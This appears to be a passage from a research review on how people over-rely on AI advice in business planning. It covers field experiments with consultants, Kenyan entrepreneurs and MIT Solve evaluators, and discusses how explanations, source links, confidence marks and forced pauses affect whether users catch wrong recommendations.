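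Chance may explain much of the accuracy result, because everyone forecast the price of the same share, only one month ahead. If Nvidia had risen far enough, the more optimistic ChatGPT group would have been more accurate. The fact that the groups revised their forecasts in opposite directions is better evidence, because it does not depend on what the share price did next. However, no group revised its forecasts without consulting ChatGPT or other people, so part of each change may have come from reconsidering the first forecast.

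Evidence on the models makes the upward movement easier to believe. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (2024) gave GPT-4 the past monthly returns of a large sample of shares and asked it to forecast the next month's. It predicted an average gain of 2.2%, and its forecasts from the median upwards were higher than the historical equivalents. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, who reported that models rank shares largely by extrapolating from their past returns. Rewording the prompt reduced this only modestly. A model that extrapolates in this way would forecast especially high returns for a share that had been climbing, as Nvidia's had.

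But executives were already overconfident before ChatGPT. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* compares the ranges GPT-4 gave with its return forecasts to those executives gave in earlier surveys. The executives expected their ranges to contain the market's return 80% of the time, but they did so only 36% of the time. GPT-4's ranges were much less misleading, so an executive who adopted both its forecast and its range might have ended up too optimistic but less overconfident.

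A sales forecast is open to the same error. If the bakery's sales have grown for two years, a model that extends the trend will predict a third year of growth. Çelebi does not report ChatGPT's own forecasts, so readers cannot calculate the executives' weight of advice or tell whether they adopted its figures or only became more optimistic.

### Small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues measured how AI advice affected the businesses of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Most of the entrepreneurs sold food or clothing or ran farms. They were 26 years old on average and earned an average profit of about 19,550 Kenyan shillings a month. In 2023 the researchers gave 322 of them a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions through WhatsApp. According to Columbia Business School, the other 318 received training guides from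 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. All 640 reported their sales and profits in up to three surveys before the researchers introduced the adviser and four afterwards.

The owners could ask anything. A coffee vendor asked how to refuse customers who drank on credit and did not pay. A hotel owner asked how to stop items from disappearing when the staff denied taking them.

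Otis and colleagues could not detect any average effect on revenue and profit. They then split the owners by whether their businesses had performed above or below the median before the experiment. In the weaker half, owners with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than owners without it. In the stronger half, the researchers report that owners with the adviser may have done more than 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. After a correction for testing several results at once, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect) was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

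Overreliance seems a natural explanation. Weaker and stronger owners asked about as many questions, on similar subjects, and received similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that every owner got both generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more, and ideas that suited their business. The weaker owners more often acted on the generic suggestions, which tended to reduce their margins or raise their costs without bringing in enough new customers. One stronger owner rented out gaming accessories in his cybercafe, and another sold cold sodas to people waiting at his car wash.

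But this evidence is about which suggestions the owners followed, and it does not show that the weaker owners followed too many. The man who sold sodas also relied on GPT-4. A weaker owner might have ignored nearly all of the adviser's suggestions, followed one to cut his prices, and lost money. Warning him to trust AI less would not have helped him choose a better suggestion.

Money may explain the split as much as judgement does. An owner can cut prices without spending anything, but has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out. A price cut also hurts a shop with thin margins more than one with plenty of customers. The researchers' diagram of how the split could arise, which is an illustration rather than a measurement, includes skill in carrying out advice as well as in selecting it.

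Another possibility is that the training guides given to owners without the adviser helped weaker businesses most. The weaker owners with GPT-4 would then look worse by comparison, even if its advice had done them no harm.

The experiment can't show whether following particular suggestions changed owners' profits, because the researchers randomised access to the adviser but each owner decided which suggestions to follow. Otis and colleagues point out that GPT-4 knew only what the owners typed, so comparing owners who asked similar questions can isolate the effect of its answers on the changes they made. That reasoning does not extend to the effect of those changes on profits. An owner may have cut prices because sales were already falling, and the price cut would then appear to have caused a loss that would have happened anyway.

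The researchers also tested for effects on seven sets of survey answers they had chosen in advance, including management practices, time management and innovation. None showed a clear effect after correction for multiple tests. The weaker owners accepted advice that was probably wrong for their businesses, which is overreliance in the broad sense. It is still unknown whether they did so because they trusted GPT-4 too much.

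### Trust among executives and specialists

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work and whose companies had at least 100 employees. It found that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees who don't manage anyone (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, Axios).

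The survey measured executives' attitudes but, as Peck notes, did not record whether they followed AI's advice when they made important decisions. Skitka's students showed how much people's attitudes and behavior can differ.

Charter's co-authors wrote that executives hand more of their thinking to AI than anyone else does. Their figures do not support this, even if it is read as a claim about trust, because the managers' share was slightly higher. With only 503 executives in the sample, the difference between executives and managers is well within the margin of error, but both groups differ from individual contributors by much more than chance would explain.

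Greater trust may also be partly justified. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, told Peck that AI is very good at giving an executive summary but less good at answering the specific problem an individual contributor faces. If so, an executive and an analyst could trust the same model to different degrees and both be reasonable, given the work they use it for. The executive would be at risk if they trusted the model as much on a question like the Kleding case as they did on summaries.

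Specialists can be much more sceptical. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026) asked five professionals who diagram business processes to try an LLM tool that makes such diagrams from written descriptions. After two weeks, the professionals' trust averaged 48.8%, below the 60% the researchers considered acceptable. They found the tool easy to use but rated its reliability at 1.8 out of 5.

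The specialists had good reasons. The tool often drew only part of the process when given a long description. When they asked for one change, it sometimes altered other parts of the diagram. It filled gaps with assumptions instead of asking questions, so an incomplete description could produce a diagram that looked complete. An LLM makes the same kind of mistake when it drafts a hiring plan without asking how many staff the bakery already has.

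This is weak evidence against overreliance. All five people worked for the same organisation, and the tool was an unfinished prototype. Low trust in an unreliable tool is appropriate and does not show that they are cautious about AI tools in general. Lauer and colleagues also did not measure how many wrong diagrams the five would have accepted.

### What raises the rate

Wrong advice is easier to resist when the user can test it. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 problems such as stacking coloured blocks in a given order. The rules fix which moves are legal, so anyone can check a plan move by move. GPT-4 solved about a third of the block problems and averaged about 12% across all the problem types in the study. Those scores are long out of date, but the paper's observation about plans without a fixed list of possible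 actions, such as an LLM's plan for a wedding or a menu, still holds. People often give such a plan the benefit of the doubt when it sounds plausible, even if nobody could carry it out.

A business plan mixes both kinds of claim: a phone call can settle the rent, but not a recommendation to compete on quality.

Consultants could have checked GPT-4's answer in the Kleding case, since 84.5% of those working without AI got the case right from the same files. But checking it meant reading the interviews and working out what they meant for the figures, which was most of the work GPT-4 appeared to have done already. How often people accept wrong advice probably depends less on whether they can check it than on how much of the task they must redo to check it.

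Expertise helps, but general ability protects people only partly. Among the consultants who did best on the practice task, those using GPT-4 still performed 17% worse on the Kleding case than those without it, according to BCG. The gap tended to be larger among consultants who had done worse on the practice task. Consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, but that figure includes those who worked without AI, so it does not show that newcomers were easier to mislead.

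Knowledge of the particular business may matter more. Cristofaro, Giardino and Muldoon, in *Entrepreneurial decision-making in the age of AI*, tested 124 entrepreneurs with and without an LLM. Those who used it found more business opportunities and assessed them in more depth, but their ideas were less original. Entrepreneurs who also knew the sector kept their originality. The experiment compared the quality of ideas and did not count how often entrepreneurs accepted the LLM's errors, so it is only indirect evidence.

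The process specialists also told Lauer and colleagues that people without modelling experience would need better output than specialists do, because they cannot easily spot errors. This is a problem for anyone selling planning tools to first-time founders, who have the most to gain from a ready-made draft but the least experience to check it against.

Time pressure has the weakest support of the three. Elliott suggested to Peck that executives turn to AI because they are under a lot of pressure to answer many questions quickly. That is plausible, but Charter did not test it, and none of the business experiments compared people with more and less time. The BCG results suggest that people follow wrong advice even when nobody is hurrying them. Consultants with GPT-4 had time left on the Kleding case, and the firm did not reward speed. They still handed in their answers 7 to 12 minutes sooner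 than their colleagues without AI, and the group that spent the least time made the most mistakes. They may have stopped reading once they had a convincing answer, in which case a later deadline would not have made them go back to the interviews.

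## Explanations attached to a proposal

Many of the consultants who used GPT-4 in the BCG experiment said they found its reasons very convincing, although on the Kleding case those reasons supported the wrong brand. Researchers use the term "narrative explanation" for the written rationale an LLM attaches to its own recommendation. LLMs usually supply one without being asked, so a founder or lender who asks for a verdict on a plan also gets an argument for that verdict.

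The case for explanations is that people can check a stated reason. Suppose the bakery's draft recommends a street because no other bakery trades within a mile. The owner can look at a map and reject the recommendation if she finds one. If the draft gave no reason, she would have no specific claim to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers expected explanations to help people spot wrong answers.

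The objection to these explanations is that a fluent one persuades people whether or not it is sound. An LLM produces its explanation the same way it produces its recommendation, by predicting plausible text, so the explanation is not a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Kim and colleagues point out that such an explanation gives reasons why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it. They also suggest that LLMs explain so much because developers often train them on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

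A user can test whether a stated reason made any difference to the model's output. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tried one method on invented cases at the bank BNY, including the choice of an adviser for a client. They changed a factor that the model had named and checked whether its output changed. They also kept that factor, removed other information, and checked whether the output stayed the same. If the model recommended a street for its lack of competitors, the bakery owner could tell it that the street has two bakeries. If it still recommends the street just as strongly, the lack of competitors probably didn't produce the recommendation, though she still wouldn't know whether the street is a good choice.

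### When checking is worth the effort

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from checking. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking more worthwhile than accepting the answer unchecked. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* applies this to an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the AI by reading the passage themselves or by studying its summary and explanation. Vasconcelos noted that both were equally hard, so it was unsurprising that people accepted the AI's decision.

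In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when:

cost of checking < chance of an error × loss from the error

Suppose the bakery's draft puts the local market for bread and cakes at about $1.2 million a year. The owner thinks the figure has a 10% chance of being badly wrong and that such an error would cost her $2,000. A check is therefore worth up to $200 to her.

In one version of the draft, the model shows its arithmetic:

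9,000 households × 60% that use a bakery × $18 a month × 12 months = $1,166,400

She can redo the multiplication, compare the $18 with receipts from her first shop, and look up the number of households. That takes half an hour, or perhaps $20 of her time. If the census lists only 4,000 households in the area, she can use that number and get $518,400.

In another version, the draft gives the same total and adds that it reflects "strong neighbourhood growth and rising demand for artisan baking". To check this, she would have to build her own estimate, which would take a day and cost her $250. She accepts the figure, which is sensible by her own reckoning. The rationale may also reassure her. If she then puts the chance of an error at 5% instead of 10%, a check is worth only $100 to her, although the figure is as likely to be wrong as before.

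Showing the arithmetic does not expose every error. The 60% may be a guess that no one can check against a census table, and the correct multiplication around it may make the figure look more reliable than it is. The calculation also doesn't show what the model left out, such as a supermarket that sells cheap bread.

Evidence from other fields is broadly consistent with this account. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, from fields including healthcare and psychology. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Greater effort to verify the advice did make people less complacent about wrong recommendations.

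Reading an explanation can cause moral discomfort as well as take effort. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. Chan found that people avoid examining an algorithm's reasons when doing so causes them such discomfort. A loan officer who avoids learning why a model rated an applicant poorly can't notice if the reason is wrong.

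### The MIT Solve experiment

The most direct evidence on explanations for proposals comes from a 2024 field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for ventures with a social purpose and offers up to $1 million in funding. Researchers from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington worked with MIT Solve staff to run the experiment during the first round of a health equity competition. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 real proposals met the minimum standard for the next round.

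GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria behind each recommendation to fail. In the experiment's three conditions, evaluators worked without AI, saw only GPT-4's recommendation, or saw the recommendation with a narrative explanation. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these conditions and randomly chose the proposals.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the researchers' latest analysis, from 2026, recommendations without explanations improved the evaluators' decisions, but those with explanations did not. The researchers judged the quality of the decisions by comparing them with those of four human experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology company Okoone's summary of the study.

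Okoone gives the evaluators' agreement with GPT-4 as roughly 75% in both AI conditions, compared with 54% among those who worked without AI. The 54% is agreement by coincidence, because these evaluators never saw a recommendation. The 21-point difference allows a rough minimum for reliance, as in the Kleding case. Without AI, 46% of decisions went against GPT-4's recommendation:

21 / 46 = 0.46

Evaluators who saw a recommendation followed it in at least 46% of the cases where they would otherwise have decided differently. Some of these changes were improvements, so the 46% figure is not an overreliance rate.

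The explanations increased compliance further, but the overall increase cannot have been large, because agreement was roughly 75% in both AI conditions. The increase mattered because evaluators who read an explanation were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject. As a result, they passed fewer weak proposals but also rejected substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced.

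The researchers also found that explanations suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against a wrong recommendation, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Neither Wright nor Okoone gives the size of this effect or of the improvement in quality, so the direction of the results is clearer than their importance.

Okoone reports that the researchers link the effect on rejections to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting a proposal is also easier to justify when the evidence is thin, and GPT-4 provided the justification. Wrongly rejecting a proposal is the worse mistake in a first round, because a funder can still turn down a weak proposal later but will probably never see a rejected one again. The researchers suggest that explanations might suit fraud or compliance checks, where more caution is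 welcome.

The experts' verdicts are themselves opinions. Nobody yet knows whether the ventures that evaluators wrongly rejected, by this standard, would have succeeded.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024) that evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. Explanations made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on an objective criterion. When it recommended a fail on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw an explanation. The 72 experts and 156 community screeners responded alike, but the researchers counted people as experts if they were affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, so the experts did not necessarily know about health.

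Lane and colleagues also tracked the evaluators' mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended a fail on an objective criterion overrode the recommendation more often, especially when it came with an explanation. The researchers interpreted this as closer scrutiny, and concluded that AI could standardise decisions on objective criteria while people remained essential for subjective ones.

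The clicks were weak evidence for that hope because the researchers did not assign anyone to click more. The extra clicks may have come from people who already disagreed with GPT-4 and were looking for a reason. More frequent overrides are also not necessarily more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an earlier experiment, with an AI that was not an LLM, in which people overrode recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanations highlighted gender. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than others.

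*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), from the same project, reported that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. An earlier working paper (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) gives the figure as 19 percentage points, which is more plausible, since a 19% increase on 54% would bring agreement to only 64%. Evaluators agreed more when an explanation was persuasive and consistent across the criteria.

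In the 2025 version, evaluators in both AI conditions made better decisions than those without AI, and explanations added no further benefit. In the 2026 version, only evaluators who saw a recommendation without an explanation did better. The researchers used the same evaluator decisions in every version, so the results differ because the analysis changed. Both versions found that adding explanations did not improve decisions, so this finding deserves more confidence than the claim that explanations cancelled the benefit of the recommendation.

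MIT Solve later used an AI screening tool in its live competitions. In an audit of 80 proposals that the tool had passed or failed, staff agreed with 70 of its decisions, according to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*. But for 53% of the proposals that both the tool and the staff failed, the staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong. They considered 63% of its written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

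Explanations are less useful for checking a verdict if correct verdicts often come with wrong reasons. A wrong reason is then weaker evidence against the verdict than an evaluator might think. She should set the reason aside and judge the proposal again rather than assume the opposite verdict is right.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The MIT Solve evaluators saw either an explanation or none, so the experiment could not show which features of an answer make people more careful. Kim and colleagues separated the effects of three features. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, a question similar to the bakery owner's about a permit. The participants looked for sources and grew suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself.

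The researchers then gave 308 participants difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional LLM called Theta. They had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, to control what each one contained. Each answer was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw every combination, so the results can't be due to one group being more trusting than another.

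Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Adding either one made participants more confident in their final answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Explanations raised confidence even when the answer was wrong.

Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. A contradiction is easy to check because the reader needs only the text. If two sections of the bakery's plan assume different customer numbers, the owner knows that at least one is wrong. If a tool makes the sections agree without checking which number is right, the owner loses that warning.

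The result for contradictions is less certain than the others because Kim and colleagues used contradictions that ChatGPT and Perplexity had produced naturally, rather than adding them to answers at random. The answers with contradictory explanations may have been less believable for other reasons too. All the questions also had a correct answer that a source could confirm. A source could confirm a claim about the bakery's permit, but not a forecast of its sales in three years.

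### Persuasive wording and checkable logic

If fluent text sways people, more persuasive text might do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each participant made 20 predictions from short tables of facts about people, judging either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult's income was above a threshold. All participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also read a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, the researchers told participants whether they had been right.

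The researchers expected persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44). Explanations did lead people to follow GPT-4o more often (p = 0.03), whether its prediction was right or wrong. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive versions slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but this needs to be tested in another experiment.

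GPT-4o was correct in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the wording of the prompt, and participants could learn from the feedback how much to trust it. A founder waits at least a year for such feedback on a sales forecast.

Explanations can also help a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw an LLM's explanation got 72.5% right, which was better than both the model alone and participants who saw experts' explanations (55.5%). The LLM's explanations made participants more likely to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, although they still corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones.

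The cost-benefit account offers a reason for the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation against the question. Readers can't verify an income prediction this way, because someone's age and education don't prove what they earn. In the bakery's plan, the owner can follow the steps from the rent to the break-even date, but not from "rising demand for artisan baking" to $1.2 million.

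According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper containing the LSAT result also described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations increase people's confidence and reliance. In one comparison, people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when they saw its explanation and 37.5% when they saw its estimated probability of being right. In August 2026 the researchers removed the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences in catching mistakes were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

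### Reasons for and against

One reply to the evidence against explanations is that researchers have mostly tested the wrong kind, those that argue only for the model's recommendation. Readers might judge better if they also saw the case against it. Palod and colleagues tested this in their experiment with entrance-exam problems. They assigned 25 participants to each of five conditions and gave each person eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

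| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 43.9% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that text | 65% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 40.9% |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that participants accepted, calculated here from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues published. The rate was 53% for participants who saw no explanation, 58% for those who saw only arguments for the answer, and 47% for those who saw arguments on both sides. Participants who saw both sides also accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation.

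Palod and colleagues write that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts increased false trust. But they measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest among participants who saw no explanation. Arguments for the answer led people to accept a few more wrong answers and many more right ones, so each accepted answer was slightly more likely to be right. For someone who will sign a loan application, the number of wrong answers accepted matters more than the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

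Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so a difference of 5 or 6 percentage points amounts to only five or six judgements and could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments helped most among participants who doubted they could solve the problem. Those who were familiar with a problem did best with the model's reasoning text or its summary, which suggests that a founder and an industry specialist may need different explanations.

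Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, which favours anything that makes people more doubtful. But if 45 of the 50 claims in a plan are right, arguments against every claim could lead the owner to discard some of the correct ones, and would take a long time to read. She might do better to ask for counterarguments only on the few decisions that would be expensive to get wrong, such as the location and the size of the loan.

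Another proposal is to explain how the recommendation differs from the user's own view. If the owner expected 200 customers a day and the model forecast 300, it would give reasons for the extra 100 rather than for the whole forecast. That could make checking easier, because she would need to examine only the difference. But the tool would first have to ask for her estimate, which is a form of cognitive forcing, so any benefit might come from making the estimate rather than from the explanation. None of the experiments by Lane, Kim, Marusich or Palod and their colleagues included this kind of explanation.

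The MIT Solve experiment on business proposals compared only recommendations without an explanation and recommendations with an ordinary narrative one. According to Okoone, its researchers suggest trying reasons for and against, warnings when the model is uncertain, and open invitations to disagree. So far, the evidence for giving two-sided arguments comes from science and maths problems, and the evidence for giving sources comes from factual questions.

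Two-sided arguments might matter most for strategic choices, where more than one option is defensible. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysis specialists to work with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists did not know about the coin flip.

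The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's final recommendation, which was set by a coin flip, had a smaller and less certain effect of 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). Every specialist heard the agent's arguments, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the recommendation. It does show how one-sided advice can hide a choice, since the agent would have argued for the other option if the coin had landed differently.

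Neither option was wrong, so the 86% does not measure overreliance. But when the researchers asked the specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A lender who asks a founder to defend a strategy could therefore hear the model's reasons again and mistake them for the founder's independent judgment.

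## Source links, confidence marks and forced pauses

Besides providing explanations, designers help users check a draft by linking claims to their sources, marking how confident the model is, or making users stop and think before they can accept the output. Any part of a tool that helps users check a draft is a validation feature. Most of the evidence on these features comes from puzzles and quizzes. BizChat is the exception, because its designers built a feature for business plans.

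### Links from the plan to the owner's words

*Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) adds an evaluation module to BizChat, with three panels for each section of the plan. The first panel shows what the owner told the program at the start and the program's summary of it. The second shows the generated text, and the third is for her ratings and comments. When she clicks a card with one of her statements, the program highlights the matching passage in the plan. If she asks for a revision, it proposes specific changes that she can edit or approve.

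Suppose the bakery owner told BizChat that a sourdough loaf costs $7, and the plan lists it at $9. With the two side by side, she can spot the error without remembering what she typed. A card with no matching passage may mean that the draft left out something she said. An invented claim, such as the $2,000 rent, should have no card. That is harder to notice because the links run from her words to the plan, so she has to look for text that no card highlights.

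These links test only whether the plan matches what the owner put in, not whether the input was right. If BizChat took last year's prices from her website, the plan will match its source and both will be wrong. She never mentioned the permit for the new ovens, so it won't appear on any card. If she guessed that the shop would serve 300 customers a day, the sales forecast will link correctly to her guess but be no better than the guess. If she clicked on a suggested answer and the module lists it among her statements, she will be checking the model's text against the model's own suggestion.

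Links to outside sources, such as a census table or a rental listing, can expose some of these errors. Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this and other experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and concluded that cues work more reliably when they make checking easier. They also distinguish between trying to verify a claim and succeeding. The owner might open a linked listing, see $2,000, and not notice that it is for a shop half the size. Sources seem to encourage people to check, but it is less clear how often those checks find the error.

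Telling the user that there is no source can also help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a product research study by Kaate and others in which people questioned AI-generated customers, who made up answers when there was no data. An explicit statement that no data exist is among the cues that have changed users' behaviour, although the reviewers doubt that many organisations' tools would show one unprompted. BizChat could do this, because its record already marks every empty field as "not found". If the plan printed those words where the rent should be, the owner would know to call the letting agent.

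### Checking plans in a group

Zhao and colleagues tried the module in three Maryland workshops with 14 attendees in total. Their local partners included a housing authority and a community lender. After using BizChat, attendees discussed how they had judged its output, first in pairs and then as a group. The links gave them something specific to discuss, because a neighbour could check the plan against the owner's words. Paper lists of criteria helped them compare one another's plans. Attendees also asked for printed copies and relied on their peers for claims they could not easily judge alone.

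The researchers later interviewed two attendees, who had both taken printed copies of their plans. One had shown hers to two people, one of whom "said it is official" and the other "wanted to bulk it up". Neither comment is about the plan's accuracy, and the first sounds like a response to its polish.

A group can catch errors that the source links don't reveal. Another baker, for example, might know about the permit. But adding a person may not be enough, since Skitka's two-person crews did not make significantly fewer errors than people working alone. The benefit probably depends on whether someone in the group knows something the owner doesn't.

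The workshops had no control group, and the researchers, who call the work early-stage, did not report how many errors the plans contained. The workshops therefore show that owners will use the links and discuss what they find, but not whether the links reduce overreliance. Testing that would require planting wrong prices and invented products in the drafts, then comparing how many remain with and without the module.

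### What calibration means

A planning tool could also mark how likely each claim is to be right. These marks help only if they are calibrated, meaning the stated confidence matches how often the claims are right. If a model marks 20 claims as 80% certain, about 16 should be right. If only 10 are, the model is overconfident.

Calibrated confidence marks can still fail to show which claims need checking. Suppose a plan contains 50 claims and 45 are right. A model that marks every claim as 90% certain is perfectly calibrated, but the owner can't tell from the marks which five are wrong. Another model marks 40 claims as certain, all of them right, and 10 as 50% certain, of which five are right. It is also calibrated, and the owner can find every error by checking those 10 claims.

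In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence matches its correctness and when it doesn't. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. Each suggestion came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. Its confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles (high when right or low when wrong), did not match on seven (high when wrong or low when right), and was moderate on the other five.

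After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence matched the answer and by 2 points, which could be chance, when it did not.

Misleading confidence did more harm by making people ignore good advice than by making them accept bad advice. When the AI was wrong, more people abandoned a right answer if it expressed high confidence than if it expressed low confidence, but most kept their answer even when its confidence was high. When the AI was right but expressed low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. A planning tool that hedged everything might therefore lead the bakery owner to delete good suggestions, such as opening an hour earlier, along with the bad ones.

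The 20 points are a generous estimate of what a confidence mark can add, because in those eight puzzles high confidence always meant a right answer and low confidence a wrong one. No LLM has marks that reliable. The comparison also used different puzzles in a fixed order, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles' difficulty may have affected the results.

On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated the advice's usefulness at 2.48 on average when the AI was highly confident and 1.87 when it was only slightly confident. Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that tuned its planning tool to please users would therefore have a reason to make it sound more confident than it should.

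Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and others in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, because people interpret probabilities poorly. They consider such exaggeration risky when the stakes are high and users can't see that the confidence is unjustified.

### Can a sales forecast carry a confidence score?

A model can attach a confidence level to any forecast. For example, it might give an 80% range of $380,000 to $460,000 for the bakery's third-year sales. To check whether such ranges are calibrated, someone has to collect many of them and see whether about 80% contain the actual result. The bakery will have only one third year, and a single result can't show whether the range was well calibrated.

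The company behind the planning tool could collect results from thousands of customers, but it would have to wait three years, and by then it would probably be using a different model. Owners whose shops had closed might not reply, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

Monthly forecasts are easier to test. If the model gives an 80% range for each of the next 12 months, nine or ten results should fall inside. If only five do, the ranges are probably too narrow, and the owner will know within a year. The test is still rough because the months are not independent. A closed road could push a whole summer's sales below the range.

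Until someone makes such a comparison, the 80% is itself a guess. It could be as far off as the ranges executives gave for stock-market returns. A confidence mark is more realistic for the rent or the price of an oven, because the developer can already compare thousands of such claims with the facts.

### Putting doubt into words

Fregosi and colleagues expressed confidence in phrases because people disagree about what percentages mean. Some earlier studies treated 75% as high confidence, and others treated it as medium. Phrases avoid false precision but are no clearer than percentages. One reader may take "moderately confident" as permission to proceed, and another as a reason to check with the letting agent.

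LLMs also tend not to signal when their answers are uncertain. Zhou, Hwang and others called this a "reluctance to express uncertainty" in a 2024 paper that Blanchard and colleagues include in their review. In the paper's experiment, people answering trivia questions could accept the model's answer or look it up themselves. A business owner faces a similar choice with each figure in her draft.

Steyvers and others (2025) found a gap between the probabilities LLMs compute for their answers and how likely people think those answers are to be right. The text of an answer may not mention these probabilities. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match them, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to Blanchard and colleagues. A planning tool could do the same with factual claims, provided that its model's probabilities are well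 calibrated. The method would not help with the missing permit, because the draft makes no claim about it that could be marked as uncertain.

### Forcing people to think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where a checklist or a short time-out can interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first plausible diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely analyse each piece of AI advice. Instead, they form a general impression, such as "this tool is usually right", and act on it, a habit that a pause is meant to break.

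The researchers tested this with 199 people and a simulated AI, not an LLM. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

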